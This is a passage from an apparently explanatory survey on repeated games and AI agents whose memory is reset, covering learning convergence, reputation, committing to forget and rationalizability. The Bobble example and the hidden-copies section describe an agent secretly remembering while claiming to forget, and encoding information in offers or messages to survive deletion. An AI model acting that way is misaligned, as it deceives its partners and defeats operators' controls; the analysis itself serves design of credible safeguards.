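The repair works in some games but not in others, depending on how three payoffs compare. The first is a player's minmax payoff, which is the lowest an opponent can hold it to by randomising when the player replies as well as it can. The second is what the player gets from its best single action if the opponent then chooses the most harmful reply. The third is what the player gets from its best single action if the opponent chooses the most harmful reply that is also in the opponent's own interest.

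| Game | Minmax payoff | Best action against any reply | Best action against a self-interested reply | Nachbar's obstacle applies | Obstacle can remain after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 0 for mutual defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Coordination, 1 for matching and 0 otherwise | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Matching pennies, 1 for winning and 0 for losing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

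The obstacle applies when the single-action payoff is below the minmax payoff for every player. This condition fails in coordination games, because a self-interested opponent wants to match. It holds in matching pennies, where Norman proves that learning and optimising still conflict if the players are impatient enough. The conflict occurs at any level of patience if the players' near-optimal strategies always give every action some probability. Pure equilibria of coordination games are therefore learnable in cases where the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is not.

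### Constructing a prior with a grain of truth

Another approach is to build a set of strategies that includes the learners' own. This seems circular, because predicting a Bayesian opponent means predicting its predictions of you. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) avoids this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle randomises when any definite answer would make itself false.

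In infinitely repeated games, players who share such an oracle can have priors that meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and with those priors their play approaches equilibrium. This avoids Nachbar's contradiction because the set need not contain the players' deterministic best replies.

"Limit-computable" means that a computer can get ever closer to the right answer, though there may be no general way to tell when it has reached it. The result shows that priors with a grain of truth can exist for very general opponents, but it is not evidence that two language models trained by different companies already have them.

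### Convergence for posterior samplers

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Norman's argument to language models. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence that these models update like Bayesians, and the models do not reliably compute best replies. Kang still assumes Bayesian updating but relaxes the assumption about best replies. The agent draws one opponent strategy at random from its posterior and plays a best reply to that strategy alone.

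If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this costs the agent at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²

compared with the best reply to its whole posterior. Here p(g) is the posterior probability of strategy g, and D is the chance that two independent draws from the posterior differ. At a belief of 0.82 that the opponent is reliable, D is about 0.30, and at 0.99 it is 0.02. The proof gives the agent no credit when the strategy it drew isn't the true one, so the actual loss is often much smaller.

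Play converges only if the sampling loss vanishes. Kang assumes that each agent considers a finite set of opponent strategies that includes the true one. The agent's posterior must also eventually concentrate on strategies that leave it with the same decision problem as the true one from that point on. If the other strategies have total probability β, the loss is at most 2β. The result excludes games where learning and optimising still conflict, such as matching pennies. Under these assumptions, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

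The result depends heavily on the assumption that the menu contains the opponent's true strategy. If the opponent is also a posterior sampler, that strategy includes its own learning and its random draws. A menu of simple rules such as tit for tat doesn't contain such a strategy, unless the opponent happens to follow one of the rules from the start. Choosing what to put on the menu therefore raises the same difficulty that Nachbar identified.

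The requirement that the posterior concentrate can also fail. Tit for tat and grim trigger make identical moves while both players cooperate, so an agent can't tell them apart from those moves, although they would react differently to a defection. Kang leaves such near-duplicates off the menus used to verify the assumption. In this case the confusion would probably do no harm, since a patient agent should cooperate with either.

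Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move and reply to it. Under similar assumptions, these agents converge to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, because cooperating benefits an agent only through its effect on later rounds.

### Five games under three decision rules

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight reasoning model, playing against a copy of itself. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. The agents received the same rules and public history but chose their moves in different ways:

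- **Direct:** the model chose a move with its reasoning switched off.
- **Predict, then act:** the model predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own.
- **Posterior sampling:** the model picked a strategy from the menu that the opponent might be using, and the procedure simulated candidate strategies against it to find the one with the highest payoff.

One lenient measure accepted both cooperative moves and one-round equilibrium moves. When the agents knew their payoffs, they scored 100% on it in rounds 190–200, except that the direct agent scored 0% in the game Lemons. In a second version, where the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations, posterior sampling scored 90.5% in the game Samaritan and 100% in the other games. The direct agent scored 94.5% in Lemons but only 69.1% in Samaritan. The predict-then-act agent scored 60.0% in Samaritan and 70.9%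 in the game Promo.

A stricter measure counted only moves on the cooperative path described in the prompt. Each cell below gives the scores for direct choice, predict-then-act and posterior sampling, in that order.

| Game | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy private observations |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: coordinate despite different preferences | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 78.6% |
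| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% / 0% / 99.5% | 0% / 15.0% / 72.7% |
| Promo: two firms time their price promotions | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 3.6% / 75.9% |
| Samaritan: one player helps, the other works or shirks | 0% / 0% / 99.5% | 5.0% / 4.5% / 79.1% |
| Lemons: a seller sets quality, a buyer decides whether to buy | 0% / 0% / 100% | 10.0% / 5.0% / 75.0% |

The experiment's prompt described the cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect it from the other, so the agents didn't have to work out an unfamiliar opponent's strategy. Kang therefore treats the result as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they expect each other to cooperate. Also, only the agents using posterior sampling simulated future rounds, so the results don't separate the benefit of inferring a strategy from the benefit of planning ahead.

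### Forgetful strategies and forgetful learners

Kang allows agents' strategies to have bounded memory, so that moves depend only on the last κ rounds. But in the convergence theorem, agents' beliefs are conditional on the whole public history. The bound therefore limits what an agent's moves respond to, but not the evidence behind its forecasts, as a short memory in the learner would.

Suppose an opponent either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. The opponent needs no memory to play either strategy. An agent that remembers one round can predict it perfectly from round two onwards, but an agent with no memory or notes must forecast a 0.5 chance of cooperation in every round.

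A predictor often needs more memory than the strategy it predicts. Kang's proof replaces a belief spread over several strategies with a single imaginary opponent that produces the same forecasts. This replacement uses the step from mixed to behaviour strategies in Kuhn's theorem, which requires perfect recall. In the running example, the imaginary opponent cooperates with probability 0.7 in round one, and with probability 0.826 after cooperating in eight of ten rounds. It has to count every move, even though both real types ignore the past. Norman notes that a belief about opponents with bounded memory may be equivalent to a strategy without bounded memory.

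Forgetting can also bring back hypotheses that the evidence has ruled out. In Kang's deterministic menus, a strategy's probability drops to zero as soon as it predicts a wrong move. If the learner reads only the last ten rounds, the wrong prediction leaves the window after ten more rounds and the strategy becomes possible again. The guarantee for posterior samplers also assumes that the agent carries out the plan it selected. After a reset, the agent can do so only if someone has stored the plan where it can read it.

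### Why regular resets leave a fixed error

Suppose a reset erases the agent's record every n rounds, and the opponent again either always cooperates or always defects. The agent has to guess the opponent's move in the first round after each reset and knows it in the others. It therefore guesses wrong in 1/(2n) of all rounds on average, however long the game lasts. With a reset every ten rounds, that is 5%.

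In the running example, learning takes longer and resets reduce accuracy more. Against a reliable opponent, an agent with a full record gradually raises its forecast to 0.9. With a reset every ten rounds, its forecast averages only about 0.80 over each cycle. With a reset every hundred rounds, the average is a little over one percentage point below 0.9.

In these examples, the prior still contains the truth, and the agent updates correctly within each run. Convergence fails because the theorem requires beliefs that depend on all of hₜ, and each reset erases the agent's record of it. If the agent wrote down its counts of cooperations and defections before each reset and read them afterwards, it would converge as before.

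### What a lossy summary does to the grain of truth

After compaction, the agent continues with the beliefs in the summary. If it treats the summary as certain, its beliefs can lose a grain of truth that the original prior had.

Suppose the summariser reports whichever type is more likely after ten rounds, and the agent treats the report as certain. A reliable opponent cooperates seven times or fewer in 7% of ten-round records, and the summariser then labels it a coin-flipper. The agent permanently assigns probability zero to the opponent's true type. The same happens with the 5.5% of coin-flippers that the summariser labels reliable.

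An agent can recover from such mistakes if it leaves some room for error. If it reads the wrong label but still gives the reliable type a probability of 1%, each further round against a reliable opponent raises that type's log odds by 0.37 on average. The agent then needs about 12 or 13 rounds to get back to even odds.

An agent's summary of past play can also discard all the evidence that would identify its opponent, even when its prior has a grain of truth. Suppose the opponent is either a coin-flipper or the copier described earlier, which repeats the agent's last move with probability 0.9. The agent chooses its own moves by tossing a fair coin, and its summary keeps only the number of times the opponent has cooperated. Both types produce the same distribution of counts, so the agent's belief that it faces the copier stays at 0.5. If it also remembers that it cooperated in the last round,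 it forecasts cooperation with probability 0.7 no matter how many rounds it has played, while a copier would cooperate with probability 0.9.

### Learning with finite recall

Players can learn to predict each other more easily when they know that their opponent's memory is limited. Norman studies coordination games in which both players know that strategies depend on at most the last κ rounds, and each starts with a uniform prior over all such strategies. If κ is large enough, some of these strategies are nearly optimal and let both players learn to predict the path of play, so play approaches an approximate equilibrium.

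Knowing that the opponent's memory is finite isn't enough, because without a known limit the agent could never rule out that the opponent's behaviour depends on something further back than it has yet had reason to consider. A fixed context window provides such a limit if the opponent is a language model with no other storage, but a file of notes removes it. Even a known limit can leave a lot to learn. In a game with two actions per player, a strategy that depends on the last ten rounds can have a different probability of cooperating after each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of those rounds, though the agent only has to learn about the sequences that come up in play.

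The learners in Norman's result still update on the full record, but the players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* would need to store only their current hypothesis about their opponent's strategy and the opponent's recent moves, which they use to test it. Each player plays a near-best reply to its beliefs, tests its hypothesis often, and adopts a new one if the test fails.

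A simple version for the running example would test after every block of ten rounds. The agent drops "reliable" if the opponent cooperated fewer than eight times in the block, and drops "coin-flipper" otherwise. A reliable opponent sometimes cooperates fewer than eight times by chance, so the agent would hold the wrong hypothesis about it 7% of the time in the long run. With blocks of 20 rounds and a threshold of 15 cooperations, that share falls to about 1%. Some error remains at any fixed block length, but the agent needs at most 20 rounds of the record.

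## What changes when others know that an agent forgets?

A partner that knows an agent forgets stops interpreting the agent's actions as responses to the past. The agent then has more trouble deterring bad behaviour, because it can't punish what it doesn't remember. It may also win trust more easily, since it can't exploit information it has forgotten. Both effects depend on what the partner believes about the agent's memory, and that belief may be wrong.

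### The same move under four states of knowledge

Suppose an agent's partner defects on Monday. A reset overnight erases the agent's record, and on Tuesday the agent cooperates. The partner wants to know whether the agent is forgiving or retaliating, and considers the two types equally likely. If the record shows a defection, a forgiving agent cooperates with probability 0.8 and a retaliating agent with probability 0.2. If it shows none, both types cooperate with probability 0.8.

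If the partner thinks the agent remembers Monday, it multiplies the odds of the forgiving type by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and its belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it knows about the reset, Tuesday's move is equally likely from both types, so its belief stays at 0.5. What the agent knows about its own memory affects how it understands the situation:

| Who knows that the agent forgets | Partner's belief that the agent is forgiving | How the agent sees Tuesday |
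|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | There may have been earlier meetings, and the partner could lie about them |
| Only the agent | 0.8 | The same, but it can pretend to remember |
| Only the partner | 0.5 | As a first meeting, so any mention of Monday looks like a mistake or a lie |
| Neither | 0.8 | As a first meeting, so it doesn't realise that its move looks like forgiveness |

Keeping the resets secret preserves some deterrence for a while. A partner that thinks the agent remembers expects it to punish a defection by defecting in return half the time, compared with 20% if the partner knows about the resets. But the partner treats each unpunished defection as evidence that the agent is forgiving. After two, its belief that the agent is forgiving reaches 0.94, and it expects punishment only 24% of the time.

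The agent is most vulnerable when only its partner knows that it forgets. The partner can defect every day without consequences, and if the agent is certain it has no past, a truthful report can't convince it otherwise.

A partner that gives the reset a probability of 0.5 can't tell whether the agent forgave or forgot. After the agent cooperates on Tuesday, the partner should assign a probability of 0.62 both to the agent being forgiving and to the reset having happened.

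### Why a reset destroys common knowledge

An event is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If an agent and its partner both saw a defection on Monday, and each saw the other watching, the defection was common knowledge that evening. After the reset the agent no longer knows about the defection, so it is no longer common knowledge, even though the partner still remembers it.

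A note can restore the agent's knowledge without restoring common knowledge. Suppose the agent and its partner agree on Monday to carry out a joint plan on Tuesday. Each gains 1 if both act, one that acts alone loses 19, and one that does nothing gets 0, so acting is worthwhile only if the other will act with a probability above 0.95. The agent's note about the agreement survives the reset with probability 0.9, so the partner can expect the agent to act with a probability of at most 0.9 and shouldn't act. An agent that finds the note can work this out, so it shouldn't act either, even though both know about the agreement.

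Confirmations don't help if they also get lost one time in ten. The agent can tell its partner that it found the note, but it is then only 90% sure that the message arrived, which is too low for it to act. If the partner replies that it got the message, it has the same doubt about its reply.

A note that survived 99% of resets would be reliable enough for this plan without confirmation. For plans with higher stakes, the players could use a log that both read at the start of every meeting, each knowing that the other does. The agent has to know this rule after the reset too, so the operator should put it in the agent's standing instructions.

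### Reputation when partners see only recent conduct

An agent with a perfect memory can still benefit from forgetting when its partners have only short records of its past play. In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) study a long-run player that meets a series of short-lived partners, each of whom sees only the player's last few periods of play.

Short records make cheating more tempting. Suppose partners trust a seller only if its last K rounds show no cheating. In a round where a partner trusts it, the seller earns 1 by being honest and 3 by cheating. In other rounds it gets only a token order, which earns nothing but goes on its record. A seller that cheats whenever it is trusted earns 3 every K + 1 rounds, which averages 1.5 per round for a one-round record, 1 for two rounds and 0.75 for three. Staying honest earns 1 per round, so a patient seller gains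 from cheating only if the record is one round long.

However, partners who think ahead wouldn't follow this rule. Suppose the record is one round long, half the sellers are always honest, and the other half cheat whenever their record is clean. Dishonest sellers then have a clean record half the time, so a partner who sees a clean record faces a 1/3 chance of being cheated. A partner who sees that the seller cheated in the last round knows it is dishonest, but can expect honest treatment this round because the seller is repairing its record. But if partners trusted sellers right after they cheated, sellers would have no reason to repair their records.

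In Liu and Skrzypacz's equilibrium, trust returns gradually, even though the partners know that the player is an opportunist. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. Informed partners trust the player and help drive its reputation up, and later partners who don't know its history bear the loss. Such bubbles occur only if later partners think the player might be honest. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, an earlier version of the work, the equilibria with and without uncertainty about the player's type are strikingly different.

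Repeatedly building trust and then exploiting it isn't always the most profitable strategy. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) models a sender whose credibility is a score that rises and falls with its conduct. Under one policy, the sender builds the score to a high level, then exploits it until it falls to a low one. Under another, the sender tells the truth below a single cutoff and exploits trust above it. If the score adjusts slowly, no policy earns more than staying at one level of credibility, which the cutoff policy achieves. Cycles earn more when demand is seasonal, and wide swings earn more when switching between honesty and exploitation is costly. A one-round record is very different from a slowly adjusting score, because a single honest round repairs it completely.

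Levine (2021) describes a reputation trap, in which a player with a bad reputation stays dishonest and so never repairs that reputation. A sufficiently patient player avoids the trap, but for an intermediate range of patience, the trap is the only equilibrium.

### Erased records and new identities

A player may also be able to shorten its own record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a long-run player can erase past actions, and its partners see only the actions that remain. They can't see how long it has played, but they know that it leaves the game with a fixed probability after each period.

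An empty record is suspicious if players can erase their records. Suppose a player leaves with probability 10% after each period. A partner who knows nothing else then assigns a 10% chance that the player is in its first period. An honest player has an empty record only in that period, while one that always cheats and erases the evidence has an empty record in every period. If the two types are equally common, a player with an empty record is honest with probability 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the chance of leaving is only 1%, that probability falls to about 1%. Honest newcomers suffer most, and they would benefit if partners could see when each player started.

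An agent that can't erase its record may be able to abandon it by taking a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that sell services under identities they can easily replace. Demand depends on both the agent's rating and the amount of evidence behind it. A better reputation brings more business, so the agent would lose more by abandoning its identity, but it could also steal more.

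Suppose an established agent earns 5 per round by being honest, and each round's payoff counts 0.95 times as much as the previous one's. Staying honest is worth 100 in total, which is more than the 80 it could steal from its customers if nobody would ever deal with it again. But if it can return under a new name and regain its old business after ten rounds without income, stealing is worth 80 + 57 = 137. The agent then stays honest only if cheating also costs it at least 37 in some other way.

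Gatta and colleagues consider a stake that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves. In this example, a stake of 40 would be enough if customers can prove the theft. But tying up money makes honest work more expensive and may reduce an honest agent's effort.

An agent's partners sometimes also have good reason to discard old evidence about it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when a provider changes the model behind an agent, earlier evidence about the agent should expire and the agent should be tested again. If the rule didn't require a new test, a provider could clear a bad record by switching models.

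### How much is memory worth?

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall, but no new information, divided by its payoff without perfect recall, under the same notion of equilibrium. In their one-player game described earlier, the value is 3/2 divided by 2/3, or 9/4. For the absentminded driver it is 3, because a driver who remembers the first exit can always take the second and earn 4 instead of 4/3.

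The value of recall has no upper limit across all games. In one example, Lenny must choose L in the first half of n rounds and R in the second half, and he gets nothing if he makes any mistake. His memory resets after every round. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, while with recall he always succeeds. The value of recall is the ratio of the two, so it is 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten rounds.

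For a player with no opponents, only absentmindedness and chance moves can make recall valuable. If a game has neither, the player can fix every action in advance and follow the plan without remembering anything. Berker and colleagues give a bound for each source:

- **Absentmindedness without chance moves:** take the path to the best outcome and suppose the player randomises at each repeated information set in the proportions that the path requires. The value of recall is at most 1 divided by the probability of following the path. For Lenny this gives exactly 2ⁿ. For the driver, whose best path has one "continue" and one "exit", it gives 4, compared with a true value of 3.
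- **Chance moves without absentmindedness:** if there is one chance move, the value is at most its number of outcomes. In their example, Dory sees which of n options chance has picked and must name it twice, but she forgets it after the first time. Recall raises her chance of success from 1/n to 1, so its value is n.

If a game has both, a combined bound multiplies the two factors. The chance bound loosens quickly when chance moves follow one another. Ten rounds of the running example contain one draw of the opponent's type and ten random moves, so the bound is 2¹¹ = 2,048, which is almost useless to a designer.

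Computing the exact value is NP-hard even with one player. Berker and colleagues also prove that choosing the best limited set of distinctions to restore is NP-hard, even if the best payoff for every option is already known. A harness designer who must decide what to keep in a small context window faces much the same problem.

### A game in which memory hurts both players

Recall can't make a lone player's best plan worse, but when there is another player, it can hurt everyone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can let an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. Bobble cooperates or defects in the trial, and if it cooperates, it faces the same choice again with Alice's real money. The payoffs below use 0.1 for the small amount in their example.

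| What happens | Bobble's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks out at the start | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then takes the money | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble can't remember whether the trial is over. If Alice stays and Bobble cooperates with probability p at each decision, Bobble's expected payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, because any attempt to steal might happen during the trial and end the game. Alice therefore trusts Bobble, and Bobble gets 2 while Alice gets 1.

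With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks out, so Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets 0.1. The value of recall for Bobble is 0/2 = 0.

Forgetting helps Bobble only if Alice believes that it forgets. If she thinks it remembers, she still walks out. If Bobble secretly remembers and Alice trusts it, Bobble earns 3 and she gets nothing, so Bobble has an incentive to claim that it forgets. If Alice thinks the claim is true with probability q, her expected payoff from trusting Bobble is q, so she should trust it if q is above 0.1, her payoff from walking out. If walking out were worth 0.9 to her, she would need to be more than 90% sure.

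### Committing to forget

Schlegel and Sun study what players could achieve if they could commit to forgetting. They start with a game with perfect recall and add an action, X, which one player may take once, before one of its moves. X doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs. It merges some of the player's later information sets, so the player forgets some of what it has seen or will see. The player can't recover what it forgets, but it remembers taking X, and the other players see it take X.

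One application is to Kenneth Arrow's information paradox, in which a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it already has it. Under Schlegel and Sun's scheme, the buyer pays through an intermediary and then inspects the information. A satisfied buyer keeps the information, and the seller keeps the money. A dissatisfied buyer gets the money back only after taking X, which makes the buyer forget the information. The buyer can therefore check the information's quality without being able to keep it for free.

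Forgetting can also replace a promise about future prices. A shop meets the same customer on two days, and the customer's valuation of the product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a shop that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, it charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. A customer who values the product at less than 0.6 waits, because buying would reveal that the shop could charge more on the second day. The shop earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If it forgets the first day and the customer knows it will, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average.

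In bargaining, forgetting helps a player ignore the other side's attempt to look stubborn. Schlegel and Sun use a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul. A buyer would pay up to $12,000 for a rug and offers $4,000, while the vendor values it at $2,000 and asks for $10,000. Each side might be a stubborn type who never concedes. Flexible players imitate stubborn ones, wait for the other side to concede, and concede themselves at a random time. On average, neither side gains more by waiting than the $2,000 it would gain by conceding at once. A prompt deal would create a total gain of $10,000, so delay can waste more than half of it.

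Now suppose the buyer can repeatedly forget how long the bargaining has lasted. To this buyer, every moment looks the same, so waiting longer can't persuade it to concede. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the buyer takes X and keeps offering $4,000, and the vendor accepts. If the buyer didn't take X and still refused to concede, the vendor would conclude that the buyer was stubborn and accept anyway.

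The gain in efficiency strongly favours the buyer, who gains $8,000 while the vendor gains $2,000. The result assumes that only the buyer can forget. If the vendor had X too, each side would want to be the one that could no longer respond to delay, and they might not agree any sooner.

### Hidden copies and other traces

These results require the other players to know that the agent has forgotten. Schlegel and Sun make this part of the definition of X, but an operator can delete one copy of a record and keep another. They propose using a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. It can prove to outsiders which program it is running, so a buyer's agent could show that its program deletes the information after a refusal. They cite a finding that such protection slows computation on Nvidia's Hopper chips by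 no more than 7%.

Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers have extracted information from these environments through the timing of memory caches, processors' speculative execution and patterns of memory access. Some defences disguise which parts of memory a program reads. The proof also covers only the program inside the environment, so it can't show that nobody copied the information before it went in. How much protection is enough depends on what a hidden copy would be worth. In the Bobble game, secretly remembering raises the bot's payoff from 2 to 3 for every customer it deceives, until customers find out.

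Perfect deletion can still leave traces in the agent's behaviour. In Schlegel and Sun's model of Arrow's paradox, the world has four possible states, and the information helps the buyer choose an action only in the first two. If the buyer refuses to pay only in the last two, it will remember its refusal after taking X and can infer that the true state is one of those two. This doesn't harm the seller, who can still sell someone else the information about which of the two it is.

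A yes-or-no decision reveals at most one bit of what the agent saw, but a counteroffer with a freely chosen price could reveal much more, and the agent could deliberately encode information in the digits. The agent might also place an order, edit a file or message another agent before the deletion, and a later run could read the result. To make forgetting credible, the operator therefore has to limit what the agent can send out between reading the information and its deletion, for example to a single "buy" or "refuse".

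## Which strategies survive iterated reasoning when players forget?

Forgetting usually lets more strategies survive. A player that forgets what its opponent gave up can't infer anything from the sacrifice. A player that will lose its record on a known date can't punish moves made just before that date. Losing count of the rounds, by contrast, can preserve cooperation that players with perfect recall would abandon.

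### Rationalizable strategies

A game's rationalizable strategies are those that survive repeated elimination. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' strategies. Each later round removes those that are not a best reply to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies, until no more can be removed. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, lists the assumptions behind this procedure: the players know the game, each maximises its expected payoff given some conjecture about the others, and all of this is common knowledge.

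Players' conjectures about each other's strategies don't have to be correct, so rationalizable strategies need not form an equilibrium. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) reviews a theorem that a strategy is rationalizable exactly when a player could use it in some model of the players' beliefs where rationality is common knowledge. The players in that model may start from different priors.

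In the following game, player 1 either takes a safe payoff of 2 or enters a coordination game with player 2. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Enter and choose A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Enter and choose B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Entering to play B gives player 1 at most 1, less than the 2 it could take instead, so this plan is never a best reply. Ordinary rationalizability eliminates only this plan. If player 2 is sure that player 1 will take the 2, it has no reason to prefer A to B, so both of its strategies survive.

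### Forward induction

Extensive-form rationalizability, which David Pearce introduced in 1984, also requires player 2 to choose well if player 1 does enter. As *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) explains, players attribute to observed behaviour the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits it. Battigalli turns this into three rules for a player's conjectures:

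- At each information set, the conjecture must allow for play having got there.
- The player keeps a conjecture until play contradicts it.
- The player always holds the most demanding hypothesis about its opponents' rationality that play has not contradicted.

When player 2 sees player 1 enter, it can still believe that player 1 is rational only if it believes that player 1 intends to play A. Player 2 therefore plays A as well. Player 1 can foresee this, so it enters and earns 3. In this reasoning, called forward induction, player 2 predicts player 1's next move from what player 1 gave up by entering.

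Critics object that in some games, the theory requires players to assume an opponent is rational just after it has made a move no rational player would make. The opponent might have made that move to mislead them. Battigalli concedes that the theory neutralises this problem instead of solving it, but he argues that it is consistent because common belief in the theory has to hold only at the start of the game.

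Battigalli restricts his analysis to finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves. The rule about keeping conjectures requires perfect recall because it depends on an order among a player's information sets. He counts one set as earlier than another only if every node in the later set follows a node in the earlier one. When an agent forgets which of two pasts it had, neither past counts as earlier than the merged information set. The rule then no longer links the agent's belief at the merged set to anything it believed before.

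Battigalli's proof also uses perfect recall to turn each player's problem into an ordinary decision tree, which the player can solve backwards from the end. An agent that forgets may not be able to do this, because its best choice at the end can depend on what it planned to do at the start.

### If player 2 forgets how player 1 got there

Suppose that chance sometimes puts player 1 straight into the coordination game without offering it the 2. Player 2 learns whether player 1 arrived by choice or by chance, but forgets this before it moves. B now survives, however small the chance is:

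- If player 1 expects player 2 to choose B, its best reply is to take the 2 when it can, and to choose B when chance puts it in the game.
- If player 2 expects player 1 to do this, it concludes from being in the game that chance put player 1 there, and its best reply is B.

Each strategy justifies the other, so iterated reasoning can't remove either. Without the chance move, player 2 could not believe that player 1 always takes the 2, because then the coordination game would never be played.

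A also survives, so iterated reasoning no longer picks out one outcome. Surviving doesn't make B likely, though. Player 2 prefers B only if they think player 1 will choose B with probability at least 1/4. If chance intervenes 1% of the time, player 2 must believe that player 1 enters by choice no more than about 3% of the time.

Because player 2 moves only once, the game tree is the same whether this player forgot the information or never had it. Technically, player 2 still has perfect recall, and Battigalli's rules apply once they allow for chance moves. B survives because player 2 lacks the information when it moves.

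An imperfect record can restore forward induction. Suppose a note about how player 1 arrived survives with probability r, and player 1 doesn't know whether it has. If player 2 reads that player 1 entered by choice, it plays A, so entering and playing A gives player 1 an expected payoff of at least 3r. This exceeds 2 if r is above 2/3, and player 1 then enters whenever it can. Even without the note, player 2 can then infer that player 1 probably entered by choice, so it plays A as long as chance intervenes less than a quarter of the time.

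### If player 1 forgets why it entered

Now suppose that chance never intervenes, but a reset separates player 1's decision to enter from its choice between A and B. We can treat the runs before and after the reset as two selves with the same payoffs. The later self doesn't remember the sacrifice or the reasons for it.

The earlier self now chooses only whether to enter, and the later self chooses only between A and B, so neither chooses the full plan "enter and play B" that forward induction removed. The earlier self can reasonably enter if it expects both of the others to choose A. The later self can no longer get the payoff of 2, so B is its best reply if it thinks the probability that player 2 will choose A is less than 1/4. Player 2 should choose B if it expects the later self to do so. Every action is a best reply to some belief, so iterated reasoning removes nothing.

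With perfect recall, the same belief would have to support both choices, because nothing happens between them to change player 1's mind. But entering makes sense only if player 1 gives player 2 at least a 2/3 probability of choosing A, and choosing B afterwards makes sense only if that probability is at most 1/4. Battigalli warns that players who change their conjectures without a good reason can end up playing a dominated strategy, and a reset between the two decisions can cause this.

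If the later self knows the rules, it may infer that its earlier self entered because it expected A. But the earlier self's expectation doesn't prove that player 2 will choose A. A note such as "I entered to play A" would help if the later self follows it and player 2 knows that it will.

The original argument applies again if a developer fixes the whole policy in advance, because "enter and play B" is then a plan that someone could choose, and it still yields at most 1. Forward induction therefore depends on whether the agent carries out a complete plan or each run decides for itself, and player 2 has to know which.

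In an example from Hillas and Kvasov's *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, player 1 can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or let player 2 make two choices. Player 2 forgets its first choice before making the second. Both players get 4 if player 2 chooses U and then L, 1 if it chooses D and then R, and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 2 plans D and R. Changing either choice alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0, so neither self has a reason to deviate, and player 1 takes the 2 rather than get 1. But if player 2 can revise the whole plan, it switches to U and L, and player 1 lets it play.

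With perfect recall, you can tell whether a plan is optimal by checking one decision at a time. Hillas and Kvasov conclude that no such shortcut works for forgetful players. They also show that an opponent needs beliefs about the forgetful player's whole plan. In one of their games, player 1 chooses T or B, forgets which, and later chooses U or D. T followed by D is dominated, and so is B followed by U. Player 2 should therefore expect U after T and D after B, even though player 1 won't remember its first move when it makes the second.

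### No general theory for forgetful players

There appears to be no general theory of rationalizability for players with imperfect recall. The existing concepts each cover only part of the problem.

Ordinary rationalizability compares complete plans, so it requires no memory during play, but it is too weak to remove B in the entry game. If it covers only deterministic plans and random draws among them, it also leaves out the best strategy for the absentminded driver.

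Splitting a forgetful player into selves avoids the technical problem, because a self that moves only once has perfect recall. This fits Reinhard Selten's view, reported in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014), that theorists should reject games without perfect recall as misspecified models. But splitting also rules out any argument that depends on one player choosing the whole plan, as in the entry game.

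Backward rationalizability seems better suited to an agent that has just been reset. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), a player using it considers only what can still happen, not how play reached its information set. B therefore survives in the entry game even if every player remembers everything. The paper's definition also assumes that information sets have an order, which absentmindedness removes.

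Theorists have also extended extensive-form rationalizability to players who are unaware of some actions. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) reports that at least one strategy always survives in such games if they are finite. Being unaware of an action differs from forgetting it, however. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) calls losing awareness an extreme form of forgetting, since the player doesn't realise it has forgotten anything, and argues that a sensible definition of perfect recall should exclude it.

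### Backward induction with a known reset date

Backward induction solves a game from its last decision to its first. For games where players move one at a time and see every move, Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome, as long as no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains the proof. Battigalli shows that extensive-form rationalizability leads to the same outcome in these games, although it may give players different plans for situations that never arise.

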